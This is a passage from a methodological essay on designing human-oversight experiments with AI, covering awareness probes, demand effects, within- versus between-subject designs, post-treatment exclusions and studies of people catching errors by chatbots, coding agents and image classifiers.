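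The scale measures whether people think they know the hypothesis, and they may be mistaken. Lambdin and Shaffer (2009), in *Are within-subjects designs transparent?*, gave 72 psychology students the within-subject versions of three well-known experiments and asked what the researcher was hoping to find. Even with very lenient marking, only 7%, 32% and 3% of the students identified the hypotheses correctly. Yet on average, the students were slightly more confident than unconfident in their answers for all three. One experiment tested whether people choose differently when a disease programme's results are described as lives saved or as deaths. One very confident student, who called this design "completely transparent", thought it was about how many people would die under each programme.

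A high score on Rubin's scale can therefore come from a confident wrong guess. The score still has some use, because a wrong guess can change behaviour too. But a participant who thinks a banner study is a test of reading speed will behave differently from one who thinks the banner is supposed to make people suspicious. The team can tell them apart by adding the open question "What do you think this study was about?"

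### Four criteria for a good probe

Newell and Shanks list four criteria for measures of awareness. The last column gives examples of how an oversight study could fail to meet them.

| Criterion | What it requires | A failure in an oversight study |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Things that don't affect the behaviour, such as wanting to look good, don't affect the answer | A code reviewer claims to have noticed a defect because missing it is embarrassing |
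| Relevance | The question covers only information that bears on the behaviour | The team asks about flattery when the participant was persuaded by the chatbot's arguments |
| Immediacy | Researchers ask during the task, if that doesn't disturb it, or as soon as possible afterwards | The team asks about the first of 20 answers after the last one |
| Sensitivity | Participants get the best conditions for remembering, such as the same cues they had during the task | The team asks about a reply without showing it again |

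Relevance is the hardest criterion to apply. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, people chose between four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to pick the pair on the far right, but denied that its position had influenced them. Newell and Shanks, following a 1978 critique, dispute that this shows people were unaware of what influenced their choice. People usually inspect such a row from left to right, and they may prefer each new item if it seems no worse than the last. They would then end up with the pair on the right while judging only quality, and would be correct to say that quality mattered to them and position didn't.

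Many claims that users don't notice sycophancy are open to the same objection. Suppose a man keeps to a bad business plan after a chatbot has praised it. He says that the praise didn't influence him and that the chatbot gave him three good reasons. He may be right about what persuaded him, but he missed that the chatbot gave only reasons in favor of his plan, because the researchers had set it up to agree. "Did the assistant give you any reasons against your plan?" is a more relevant question than "Were you influenced by flattery?"

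A study that concludes people were unaware of something relies on a null result, which a poor probe can easily produce. In *The Problem of the Null in the Verification of Unconscious Cognition*, Uhlmann summarises Newell and Shanks as arguing that more reliable and valid measures find more awareness. Sher and Winkielman (2014) add that research on unconscious influence has perverse incentives. "Users were manipulated without noticing" is a more striking finding than "users half noticed", and a vague question asked late is more likely to produce it.

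### Suspicions that participants keep to themselves

Even a well-designed probe depends on people being willing to answer honestly. *The good-subject effect* tested this by having a confederate (someone secretly working for the researchers) tell 100 participants the supposed hypothesis before they began. The participants tended to act in ways that confirmed it, though this depended partly on their attitude to the experiment or the experimenter. None of them admitted afterwards to having been told anything.

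Other experiments had similar results. When Sagarin, Rhoads and Cialdini (1998) had a confederate give 81 people the answer to a task, only one of the 81 admitted receiving it. Newberry (1973) found that between 30% and 80% of participants lied about having received such information, and more of them lied to an experimenter than on a questionnaire. Golding and Lichtenstein (1970) got more admissions by telling people that honest answers mattered for the scientific integrity of the study. Researchers studying oversight can easily act on both findings by putting the probe on a screen with nobody watching and explaining that a "yes" will not affect payment.

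These experiments probably overstate how much people conceal in an ordinary study, because a participant tipped off by another student may keep quiet to protect that student. Someone who worked out the hypothesis alone has no such reason. Even so, a low count of participants who report awareness is weak evidence that few were aware.

Pointed questions could also make people report suspicions they never had. In an interview with the Association for Psychological Science, the psychologist David Chester worried that asking participants about suspicion leads them to reinterpret the whole study with suspicion. The best direct test, reported in *No evidence that post-experiment beliefs about deception cause participants to overreport suspicion*, doesn't support him. In two experiments, researchers told some participants before the probe that they had used deception. Although this is about as leading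 as a probe can get, these participants did not report more suspicion, and their suspicions did not match what the researchers had admitted.

False reports are a bigger concern when the question is about what appeared on the screen. In the chatbot label study described earlier, many people who had seen no label remembered one. The question may have suggested the memory, or participants may have been thinking of labels on other websites. Researchers can't tell which, but without a control group they would have mistaken these reports for real noticing.

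### How the design changes the question

The question "Did the two assistants differ?" makes sense only in a within-subject study. It is also a leading question, because participants will assume the researcher has a reason for asking. A participant who noticed nothing can search for a difference and will usually find one, since no two chatbot conversations are alike.

The open question "Did anything about the assistant strike you?" works in both designs and suggests much less than a comparative question, but people answer it only if something stood out. Someone who faintly sensed that the assistant was a bit too agreeable may not think it worth typing. If a within-subject study uses the comparative question and a between-subject study uses the open one, participants in the within-subject study will probably report noticing more, even if they didn't.

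A rating question such as "How agreeable was the assistant, from 1 to 7?" detects weaker impressions, but separate groups may interpret the scale differently. Asking for a count reduces this problem. The question "In how many of the ten conversations did the assistant disagree with you?" has a correct answer, which the team can look up in the transcripts, and it means the same thing to people who saw one assistant as to people who saw two.

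Awareness probes are harder to time in a within-subject study. A between-subject team can ask about the AI as soon as the task ends, because there is no later task for the question to affect. If a within-subject team asks after the first batch whether the assistant ever agreed with something wrong, participants will watch for agreement in the second batch. If the team waits until the end, participants have to remember the first assistant after using another one. The team can instead probe a random half of the participants early and compare their second batch with everyone else's. It then gets prompt answers from that half and can measure how much the question changes behaviour.

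### Groups for whom the correct answer is "no difference"

To interpret these answers, a team needs to know how often people report something that wasn't there. Research on *inattentional blindness*, the failure to notice something in plain view while concentrating on something else, shows how to measure this. Studies traditionally ask whether people noticed anything unusual and take "no" to mean that they saw nothing. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, using five experiments with about 25,000 people.

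In one experiment, people counted how often white squares bounced off the edges of a box. For three quarters of the participants, a coloured shape also crossed the screen for five seconds. Of those shown the shape, 71% said they had noticed something new, as did 7.2% of those shown nothing extra. Each person answered only once, so the team pooled the answers as if they came from a single observer. The pooled rates give a sensitivity (d′) of 2.0 and a criterion of 0.45, which means people were reluctant to say "yes".

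Because of that reluctance, people's answers understated what they had perceived. In a simpler experiment, a red line flashed up on the left or right while people judged the arms of a cross. Those who denied noticing anything unusual then had to say which side the line had been on, and 63.6% chose correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In a larger version, even people who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing did better than chance as a group.

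Participants in an oversight study have similar reasons to be cautious. Someone with a vague doubt about a chatbot may say "no" when asked if they noticed anything, because they expect to be asked for an example and don't have one. The inattentional blindness experiments used flashes and moving shapes, so the effect may differ in size for paragraphs of text, but a "no" alone is clearly a poor measure of what someone perceived.

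An oversight team can copy this arrangement by giving some participants the same assistant twice, under two names. For them, the correct answer to "Did the two assistants differ?" is "no". If the design already gives some people the same condition in both periods to estimate carryover, those people can serve as this control. Including such a group also lets the team ask a fairer question without lying: "Some people used the same assistant twice and others used two different ones. Which do you think you did?"

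Suppose that 50% of people with two different assistants report a difference, and so do 30% of people with the same assistant twice. If those who noticed nothing guess "different" equally often in both groups, the share who really noticed is

(50% − 30%) / (100% − 30%) = 29%

A reader who saw only the 50% would greatly overestimate how common noticing was. The team needs about 93 people in each group for an 80% chance of telling 50% from 30%. Most interview studies are too small for this, and few have a control group. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), for example, asked 24 people about differences between two chatbots, and either 50% or 29% noticed, depending on whether one counts any difference or only those related to sycophancy.

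In a between-subject study, the control group uses an ordinary chatbot and answers the same questions. If 40% of people with a sycophantic chatbot say it agreed with them when they were wrong, and 35% of people with an ordinary one say the same, the probe has mostly measured what people believe about chatbots in general. Researchers can check the transcripts to see whether the ordinary chatbot did agree with some of them when they were wrong.

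A recognition question sometimes needs no control group. For example, participants could be asked, "One of the two assistants was set up to agree with you more. Which one?" Guessing would give an average score of 50%, provided that half the participants used the sycophantic assistant first. This question has to come last because it reveals the manipulation.

### Why dropping aware participants is unsafe

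Excluding participants who guessed the hypothesis can bias the comparison between groups. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but if the treatment affects who guesses, the exclusions remove different kinds of people from each group.

Suppose a warning banner has no effect on error detection. With or without it, attentive people, who make up half of each group, detect 60% of errors, and the rest detect 20%. The banner lets the attentive people in the warned group work out what the study is about, while the unwarned group sees nothing that would reveal it.

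| Who stays in the analysis | Unwarned | Warned | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 40% | 40% | 0 points |
| Everyone who did not guess the hypothesis | 40% | 20% | −20 points |
| Everyone except warned people who forgot the banner | 40% | 60% | +20 points |

Dropping the people who guessed removes every attentive person from the warned group and none from the unwarned group, so a useless warning appears to do serious harm. In the last row, the team instead drops people who forgot the banner because they "didn't receive the treatment". If only inattentive people forget it, the same warning appears to work well.

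Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, warn that researchers often distort their results in this way without realising it. A *manipulation check* is a question that tests whether participants took in the treatment, like the one about the banner. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, found 59 articles and 36 dissertations that had dropped participants because of a check made after the treatment.

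The problem remains even when equal numbers are dropped from each group, because different kinds of people may fail the check in each. Aronow and colleagues repeated a survey experiment about a nuclear strike on a terrorist weapons laboratory. Failure rates in two versions were similar, at 6.4% and 7.5%, but the people who failed differed. The original study had dropped everyone who misjudged how much more effective nuclear weapons would be than conventional ones. When Aronow and colleagues kept these people in, a moderate nuclear advantage raised support for a nuclear strike about as much as a large one did, a pattern that dropping them had hidden.

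They also work out how much can be learned from the remaining data about people who would pass the check in every condition. In the warning example, these are the inattentive people, who never guess the hypothesis. The warned people left in the analysis are all inattentive and average 20%. Half of the unwarned group are also inattentive, but the team can't tell which half. Their average could be anywhere from 20%, if they are the lowest scorers, to 60%, if they are the highest. So the warning's effect on inattentive people could be anywhere from −40 points to 0. This range includes the true effect, which is 0, but is too wide to be of much use.

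A within-subject study avoids the error in the table because dropping a person removes both of that person's scores. The inattentive people who remain detect 20% in each condition, so the estimated effect is correctly zero. But if the warning helped only attentive people, dropping them would hide its benefit completely. Dropping people can also reintroduce bias if one order of conditions makes the hypothesis easier to guess. For example, people who see the banner appear halfway through may guess it more often than people who start with the banner. Dropping the guessers then leaves unequal numbers in the two orders, so practice effects no longer cancel.

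Chester also objects that people from groups that scientists have exploited have good reason to be suspicious of research, so a rule that drops suspicious participants will drop more of them. He would use suspicion probes in pilot studies but not to decide whose data to exclude.

Researchers can safely drop people who fail an attention check before the treatment, since the treatment can't have affected who fails. The result then applies only to attentive people, so a team that wants to know how a warning affects ordinary users should keep everyone. If the check comes after the treatment, the main analysis should include all participants, whatever they say they guessed.

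If the team wants to know whether hypothesis awareness changed the result, it can assign awareness at random, as Mummolo and Peterson did in their surveys. Robinson did the same in a laboratory study of eating with 84 participants and two sessions. Before the second session, Robinson led some participants to believe that the researchers expected them to eat more than they had in the first. An oversight team could tell a random half of its participants that the study tests whether the banner helps. If the banner's effect is the same in both halves, knowing the hypothesis made little difference, though the comparison can't rule out demand effects if most of the other half had already guessed the hypothesis.

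## Experiments that run the same test with both designs

To check whether seeing both conditions changes how people behave, researchers can run the same experiment with each design and compare the results. This is more direct than using awareness probes, which can hint at such a change. Charness and colleagues discussed within-subject and between-subject experiments to work out which studies are most likely to give different answers under the two designs.

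The best-known cases in which the two designs disagree don't show how common disagreement is. Hsee built the dictionary experiment to produce a reversal, and Gul and Lian studied auditors because accounting researchers were already arguing about them. Measuring how often the designs disagree requires taking ordinary experiments and randomly assigning people to see either one condition or both, as political scientists have done with opinion surveys.

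### Six survey experiments, one of them within-subject

Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) compared designs in six survey experiments (*Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*). They found that asking for people's opinions more than once tended to give the same results as asking once, with much greater precision, and they encouraged other researchers to do it. Liu and Zhang report that 83 peer-reviewed studies cited this work within four years to justify asking more than once, and that 33 of them used a within-subject design.

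However, only one of the six experiments was within-subject. Others used a *pre-post* design, in which people answer the same question before and after a treatment but each person gets only one treatment. In one of these, people gave their views on genetically modified organisms before and after reading either a favourable or an unfavourable message about them. Because each person read only one message, the experiment can test whether asking a question twice does any harm, but not whether showing people both messages does.

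To study carryover tests, Liu and Zhang used a within-subject survey experiment that described the same spending as "welfare" and as "assistance to the poor". Americans support the spending more when it is called "assistance to the poor". The estimated effect of the wording on support was 0.289 points based on only each person's first answer, and 0.278 points based on both answers. Using both answers reduced the standard error from 0.070 to 0.033.

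The two estimates are very close, but 453 people are too few to show that the designs agree. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a carryover gap only if the gap was at least 0.34 points, which is larger than the whole effect of the wording. To illustrate this, Liu and Zhang subtracted 0.20 points from the second answers of everyone who had started with "welfare". This cut the effect in the second answers from about 0.27 points to about 0.07, but the carryover test result was still not significant.

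### The same question with 13,000 people

Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) ran a much larger test in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*. They gave six survey experiments to 13,163 American adults from AmeriSpeak, a panel that recruits people at random, and from Prolific and Lucid, which people join by choice. They asked each person for one answer in two randomly chosen experiments and for two answers in the other four.

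Three of the six experiments were within-subject. One repeated the welfare experiment. In another, participants answered questions about affirmative action for women or for racial minorities, and in the third, about opening a clinic for opioid addiction either two miles or a quarter of a mile from their home. The table gives the effect of each change in wording, in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

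| Experiment and sample | Each person saw one wording | Each person saw both | Change in effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare, AmeriSpeak | 20.2 | 15.9 | −21% |
| Welfare, Prolific | 16.5 | 11.0 | −33% |
| Welfare, Lucid | 16.9 | 13.5 | −20% |
| Affirmative action, AmeriSpeak | 9.5 | 7.9 | −17% |
| Affirmative action, Prolific | 9.4 | 5.3 | −43% |
| Affirmative action, Lucid | 9.4 | 7.9 | −15% |
| Clinic, AmeriSpeak | 11.3 | 10.1 | −11% |
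| Clinic, Prolific | 7.1 | 12.6 | +77% |
| Clinic, Lucid | 4.7 | 5.0 | +8% |

In all nine comparisons, the wording had a statistically significant effect in the same direction in both designs. The effect was smaller in seven of the nine when people saw both wordings, and the difference between designs was significant in three (welfare on AmeriSpeak and Prolific, and the clinic on Prolific).

Across all 18 comparisons, including the pre-post ones, asking twice shrank the effect by 20% on average (95% confidence interval 11.5% to 28.5%). For the nine within-subject comparisons, the average reduction was 15%, which could be due to chance (p = 0.15). Excluding the clinic result from Prolific raised that average to 23% and made it significant, but this is weak evidence because the result was excluded for looking odd.

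These averages understate how much the effect shrinks in second answers. Half the answers in the two-wording version are first answers, given before participants saw the other wording. If those show the full effect, a 20% fall overall means the effect in second answers fell by about 40%.

The smaller effects in the within-subject designs also count against the usual objection to those designs, that participants who see both conditions exaggerate the difference to please the researchers. Some participants may have done so, but something else outweighed the exaggeration in most of these comparisons.

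Showing each participant both wordings cut the standard error by a median of 58%, so the within-subject design needed less than a fifth as many people for the same precision. Jordan and colleagues then simulated a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations, assuming that asking twice shrinks the measured effect by 20% and halves the standard error. With about 400 people, the within-subject design missed the true value by 0.052 on average and had 89% power, compared with 0.079 and 52% for the between-subject design. With about 1,600 people, the average errors were almost equal (0.041 within-subject and 0.040 between-subject). They recommend the within-subject design by default, except when a large study is meant to measure the exact size of a large effect or when the topic is especially sensitive.

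### A defence of a within-subject study of AI

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested whether nuclear threats are more believable when an AI system controls the launch. The study asked 800 members of the British public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. Everyone first read a vague Russian warning to NATO and estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored it. Each person then read one of two explicit nuclear threats, which left the final decision either to Vladimir Putin or to a computer, and estimated the chance again. A later survey showed 117 members of parliament (MPs) the vague warning and both explicit threats.

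Schwartz and Horowitz cite Clifford and colleagues for the claims that the two designs give similar results and that within-subject designs have standard errors 20% to 58% lower. They add that if people want their answers to be consistent, the measured effects will be too small, which makes the test harder to pass.

This defence works fairly well for the public survey's comparison between Putin and the computer, because participants were giving opinions about an imagined crisis, much as they do in other political surveys. The comparison was also between-subject, since everyone first read the same vague warning and each person then read only one explicit threat. The estimated chance of nuclear use was 12.3 percentage points higher when the computer was in control.

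It works less well for the comparison between vague and explicit threats. The share of people who thought nuclear use more likely than not rose from 35% after the vague warning to 56% after an explicit threat. But the vague warning always came first, whereas the welfare experiment randomised the order. People may become more pessimistic simply by thinking about a crisis for longer, and the study can't separate that from the effect of the explicit threat. The 21-point rise is probably too large to come only from longer thinking, but a third group that read the vague warning twice would have shown how much of it did.

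The MPs' results are harder to interpret. They thought nuclear use only 0.56 points more likely when the computer was in control, and Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that politicians may understand nuclear deterrence better than the public does. However, the MPs also read both explicit threats, and their rating of the first may have kept their rating of the second close to it. Their version was also milder, because it didn't say that a computer would make the final decision. The milder wording can't be the whole explanation, since about 1,060 members of the public read it in another survey and still found the automated threat more credible. The sample and the design also changed at the same time, so the study can't separate their effects.

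The MPs were slightly less willing to defy the automated threat than the one Putin controlled, by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, so they did not simply repeat their first answers. Schwartz and Horowitz randomised the order of the two explicit threats, so they could examine the role of the design further by using only the first one each MP read, which would match the design of the public survey. If the estimates had a standard deviation of 30 points, 117 MPs would give about a 60% chance of detecting a 12.3-point difference, so a null result would still be weak evidence.

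### What changes when people look for errors

The surveys are a poor guide to oversight because they lack three features of most oversight tasks: the errors are hidden, participants sometimes find out whether they were right, and they can learn to check better. In a survey about welfare, for example, answering the first question doesn't make respondents better at giving their opinion on the second.

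Oversight experiments also usually present new items in each condition, so participants, unlike those in the surveys, have no earlier answer to be consistent with. This could make carryover weaker than in the surveys, though another difference could make it stronger. In the worked example where people learned to check from a warning, carryover cut the effect from 15 points to 9. A researcher who assumed the surveys' 20% shrinkage would correct the 9 to about 11, still well short of 15.

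The survey results should apply better to ratings, because a participant who rates a chatbot's trustworthiness once with a banner and once without answers the same question twice, as the survey respondents did.

A brief search found no human-AI experiment that randomly assigned people to a within-subject or a between-subject version, or that reported first-period and full-sample estimates side by side. The closest was *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), which examined whether people benefit from believing that an AI system is adapting to them when it isn't. Its first experiment was between-subject, so that people's experience of one system wouldn't affect their evaluation of another. Its second was within-subject, which gave more statistical power and let participants compare the supposed AI with no adaptation. But the researchers did not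 randomly assign people to one experiment or the other, and the two experiments offered different comparisons, so a difference in results could have several causes.

Comparing separate studies has the same problem on a larger scale. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed user studies of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced an AI's decision. About 22% of the studies were purely within-subject, 22% purely between-subject and 48% mixed, which is enough of each to compare their average effects. But researchers tend to use within-subject designs when participants are scarce experts, and between-subject designs when a task can't be repeated. If saliency maps helped more in the within-subject studies, the experts or the tasks might be responsible rather than the design. The comparison is more useful when the designs agree, because a finding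 that appears across many studies of both kinds probably doesn't depend on the design.

With the figures from the worked example, a direct test that randomly assigned equal numbers of people to each design would need about 1,960 people for an 80% chance of detecting the 6-point difference between the two estimates. Comparing the two periods of a counterbalanced study would need only about 590 people, as calculated earlier, but would miss any effect of knowing from the start that a second condition was coming. Most single experiments are smaller than either, but researchers who have already run counterbalanced studies could publish their first-period estimates with almost no extra work, and a review could then combine them.

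### Features that predict different answers

The two designs are likely to give different results when people answer nearly the same question twice and remember what they said. The clearest case is the welfare experiment, where asking twice shrank the effect. To test whether memory played a role, Jordan and colleagues asked people in their three pre-post experiments whether their opinion had changed since earlier in the survey. Asking twice shrank the effect by 54% among people who described the change in their answers correctly, and by only 2% among the rest. This is suggestive at best, because the treatment affected who answered correctly, which is the same problem as dropping participants after a treatment. If memory does matter, the effect will shrink more among careful reviewers than among distracted survey-takers. Putting other questions between the two answers didn't reduce the shrinkage.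 The effect shrank slightly more when the answers were further apart, although most people finished the whole survey in ten minutes or less.

A second condition can also give people a reason to change their minds, and the within-subject effect may then be larger. *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments* tested whether people stick to their first opinion or revise it after reading further arguments about a policy. Two survey experiments supported revision. An argument offers a new reason, whereas changing "welfare" to "assistance to the poor" doesn't, which may explain why the results went in opposite directions. An oversight experiment that shows people an AI's answer first alone and then with a critique is more like the experiments on policy arguments.

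Larger effects, and even reversals, are also likely when *the thing that varies is hard to judge alone*, as with the number of entries in a dictionary. This may also apply to the clinic experiment, since someone who reads only that a clinic would be two miles away may not know whether that is near or far, but two miles is clearly further than a quarter of a mile. On Prolific, seeing both distances raised the effect from 7.1 points to 12.6. The other two samples showed almost no increase, so the one on Prolific may be partly due to chance.

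It is less certain that an obvious right answer predicts when the two designs will give different results. It could explain why Gul and Lian found a significant effect of auditors' consulting only in their within-subject design, but low statistical power could also explain this. Jordan and colleagues still advise caution on very sensitive topics, which their own experiments did not cover.

For oversight, the most important feature is probably learning that lasts. *Creating benchmarkable components to measure the quality of AI-enhanced developer tools* (2025) describes an experiment that timed software developers on a task with or without AI features. The researchers ruled out a within-subject design because developers would be faster the second time they did the task, whichever tools they had. Using a different task the second time would avoid this, but developers could still carry over general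 skills, such as knowing where the AI's code tends to fail. Learning matters less when the task doesn't depend on it, which may be why experience with a good or a bad image classifier had so little lasting effect on people who could look for the face themselves.

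## Experiments on detecting AI errors

Participants who get better at checking during a study complicate any experiment on AI errors. A more basic problem is that experiments differ in what they count as a detected error. Some require the participant to flag the error, some require the participant to correct it, and others only require the participant not to follow the wrong output.

### What counts as detection

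The coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues shows how much the definition matters. In 71 of its tasks, an AI agent's code had a silent defect, a mistake that the automatic checks didn't reveal.

| What the programmer did | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Checked anything beyond the required automatic checks | 65 | 92% |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 49% |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 | 42% |
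| Fixed the defect | 28 | 39% |

In five tasks, programmers saw the evidence that revealed the defect but misread it. In four, they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. Two of the 28 fixes came about in other ways, such as reading the code. Asking programmers to flag defects would therefore have produced a slightly higher rate than requiring a working repair, and counting any extra checking as oversight would have produced a rate of 92%.

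Not following a wrong output is a looser standard than detecting the error. In many experiments, participants answer a question while seeing the AI's advice, and researchers count how often they give the wrong answer the AI recommended. If there are only two possible answers, someone who ignores the advice and tosses a coin will avoid the AI's wrong answer half the time on average, without detecting any errors.

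People who are good at the task can also reject wrong advice without noticing that it is wrong. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), participants classified pictures of tissue samples. Those without AI got 96% of one type of sample right. When an AI labelled those samples wrongly, unwarned participants still got 65% right, but many of them may have answered from the picture alone. Afterwards, 81% of the unwarned participants said they had noticed errors in the AI's advice.

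An "I don't know" option lets participants avoid either following the AI's advice or correcting it. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people used this option much less when AI advice was available, even when the advice was wrong. Paying them for correct answers made them more likely to override the AI, but they still said "I don't know" less often than without AI advice. An experiment that forces a choice may therefore record participants as trusting the AI when they are unsure.

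Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for any of these measures. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) used an AI that was right 92.5% of the time, so a participant who always agreed with it would score 92.5% without catching any of its errors. The researchers also measured how often participants agreed with the AI.

Accuracy can also rise without people catching more errors. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people an AI model's two most likely answers to questions on which the model had low confidence. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points where the AI's suggestion was right, but only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

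### Programmers checking a coding agent

Dissanayake and colleagues first interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who described programming as a common setting for accepting AI's work without much checking. They then ran the main experiment with a separate group of 36 programmers, aged 19 to 35, who had at least basic Python skills.

The agent edited the code directly. Participants could read the code, change it, run it on their own examples or ask the agent questions. They had to pass automatic checks before handing over their work, but they were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

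The six tasks came in two rounds of three. Each round contained one correct program, one with a silent defect and one with a visible failure (the blatant defect described earlier). A comment explained the visible failure. In a billing task, for example, the silent defect made the program ignore refunds. Running the supplied example again might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

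The team varied the order of the three kinds of output between participants but kept each participant's order the same in both rounds. It also varied which set of tasks came first. Between rounds, participants saw how their first three programs had performed.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks (28%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks in the second round, but they targeted the checks better and interpreted the results better. The share who recognised the defect from their own evidence rose from 31% to 54%.

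Participants' confidence hardly changed between rounds. Those who missed a silent defect rated their confidence in the finished program at an average of 4.12 out of 5 in the first round and 3.94 in the second, while those who fixed it averaged 4.30 and 4.22. Seeing their results may have helped participants find defects, but there was no clear sign that it helped them judge when they had missed one.

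Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, but only for comparing a person with themselves. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher for the one they fixed. People who generally rated themselves high were not reliably more thorough than those who rated themselves low. Each person uses the rating scale differently, and a within-subject comparison deals with this problem well.

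### Practice, feedback and suspicion

Participants may have improved in the second round because they had practised on three tasks, because their results showed them what they had missed, or because they now had reason to suspect the remaining tasks. These explanations are hard to separate. One participant who had failed a task in the first round thought "there might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly afterwards.

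Counterbalancing the task sets rules out the possibility that one set was easier, but it can't separate these explanations, because everyone still reached the second round with practice, results and experience of faulty code from the first.

Randomly assigning people to different first rounds would separate them. Everyone would then do the original second round.

| First round | Results shown? | What the difference from the row above would measure |
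|---|---|---|
| None | – | – |
| Three correct programs | No | Practice, plus any trust gained from good code |
| One correct program, one silent defect, one visible failure | No | Having met faulty code |
| One correct program, one silent defect, one visible failure | Yes | Having seen the results |

The third group, which completes the original first round but doesn't see its results, would be the most useful single addition. If that group also fixed about half the silent defects in the second round, seeing the results could not explain the improvement. The comparison would need about 66 people per group for 80% power, even if seeing the results accounted for the whole rise from 28% to 51%.

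Even then, the results might work by teaching people how to check or by making them suspicious. Including correct programs in the second round could help distinguish these effects. A suspicious programmer would probably spend longer on correct code too and might change parts that already worked, while someone who had learned to test refunds would have less reason to do either.

The study also compares tasks within rounds. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came directly after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when a correct program came between the two. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people check more carefully for a short time, though they call the evidence suggestive.

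The pattern doesn't fit that explanation very well. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round. If the extra care had merely worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39%, but it fell to 9%. Given the small numbers, the 50% rate directly after a failure is also not clearly different from 39%. Most of the contrast comes from the very low rate in the 11 tasks, which only six people completed.

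The 39% is also not a clean baseline, because half of those tasks were in the second round, when participants had already encountered a visible failure and seen their results.

Although the study is within-subject, this comparison is between-subject because each person kept the same order in both rounds. Twelve people had the failure directly before the silent defect, and six had a correct program between the two. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, so one or two extra beginners among the six could have made a large difference.

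Task difficulty matters for the same reason. Only 1 of 12 people fixed a program that wrongly merged back-to-back classes in a timetable, while 9 of 12 fixed one that ignored refunds. If 11 tasks were split evenly between the two hardest defects, people would be expected to fix about two even if their attention didn't fade. The contrast remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for each task's average, but each average comes from about 12 people. Only two of the six tasks appeared in both groups, so the adjustment can't replace a direct comparison on the same defects.

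### Warnings about AI error

Vicente and Matute varied their warnings between participants. In all three experiments, participants diagnosed a fictional disease by judging whether a tissue sample contained more dark or light cells. An AI labelled 60 samples, 10 of them wrongly. The wrong labels were always on the same type of sample, which had a 60:40 split of colours. Participants then judged 25 more samples without the AI.

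In the first experiment, one group was told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another was told that 80% were correct, and a third was given no figure. The other two experiments used a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misclassified the type of sample that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment and group | Errors while the AI was on | Errors after it was switched off |
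|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people): told 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1: told 80% correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1: told nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 people): general warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 people): general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: general warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

The warnings in the first two experiments reduced errors without making people reject many more correct labels, so general wariness doesn't explain the benefit. In the first experiment, for example, people misclassified 5% to 7% of the equally mixed samples that the AI had labelled correctly, whatever they had been told.

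The third experiment repeated the second with new participants, but this time the warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. Vicente and Matute conclude that it still reduced the bias that remained after the AI was gone, because only the unwarned group made significantly more errors than the group that never had AI. However, the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly from each other, so this result doesn't establish that the warning helped. Together, the experiments suggest that a warning can help people reject wrong advice but may not do so reliably.

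The third experiment also shows how much a within-subject comparison could underestimate the AI's effect. While the AI was on, unwarned people made errors on 35% of the samples it got wrong, compared with 4% for people without AI, a difference of 31 percentage points. Comparing the unwarned group's two phases would have shown a difference of only 11 points, because having used the AI still affected their answers after it was switched off, when they made errors on 24% of such samples.

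Knowing that an AI makes mistakes is also different from knowing which of its labels are wrong. In the first experiment, people who were told nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated that 22% of the labels were wrong. Their estimate was closer to the true 17% than the other groups' estimates, but they followed wrong labels more often than any other group.

The timing of the advice may also matter. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people to judge the guilt of defendants in three fictional criminal cases. The AI was wrong in all three. People were less accurate if they saw its assessment before giving their own judgment than if they saw it afterwards. Each person did the task in only one order, which avoided carryover between the two.

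### When errors appear and how common they seem

In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) varied when an AI made its only mistake and whether that mistake was mild or severe. They randomly assigned each of 364 people to one of 16 conditions. Each person saw 14 images that an AI had classified for military security or for social media moderation. The AI either wrongly flagged one harmless image, at the beginning, at the end or at a random point, or made no mistake.

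Participants then rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5. When the error came at the end, trust averaged 2.72 if the error was severe and 3.35 if it was mild. Across both levels of severity, trust averaged 3.01 for errors at the end and 3.11 for errors at the beginning.

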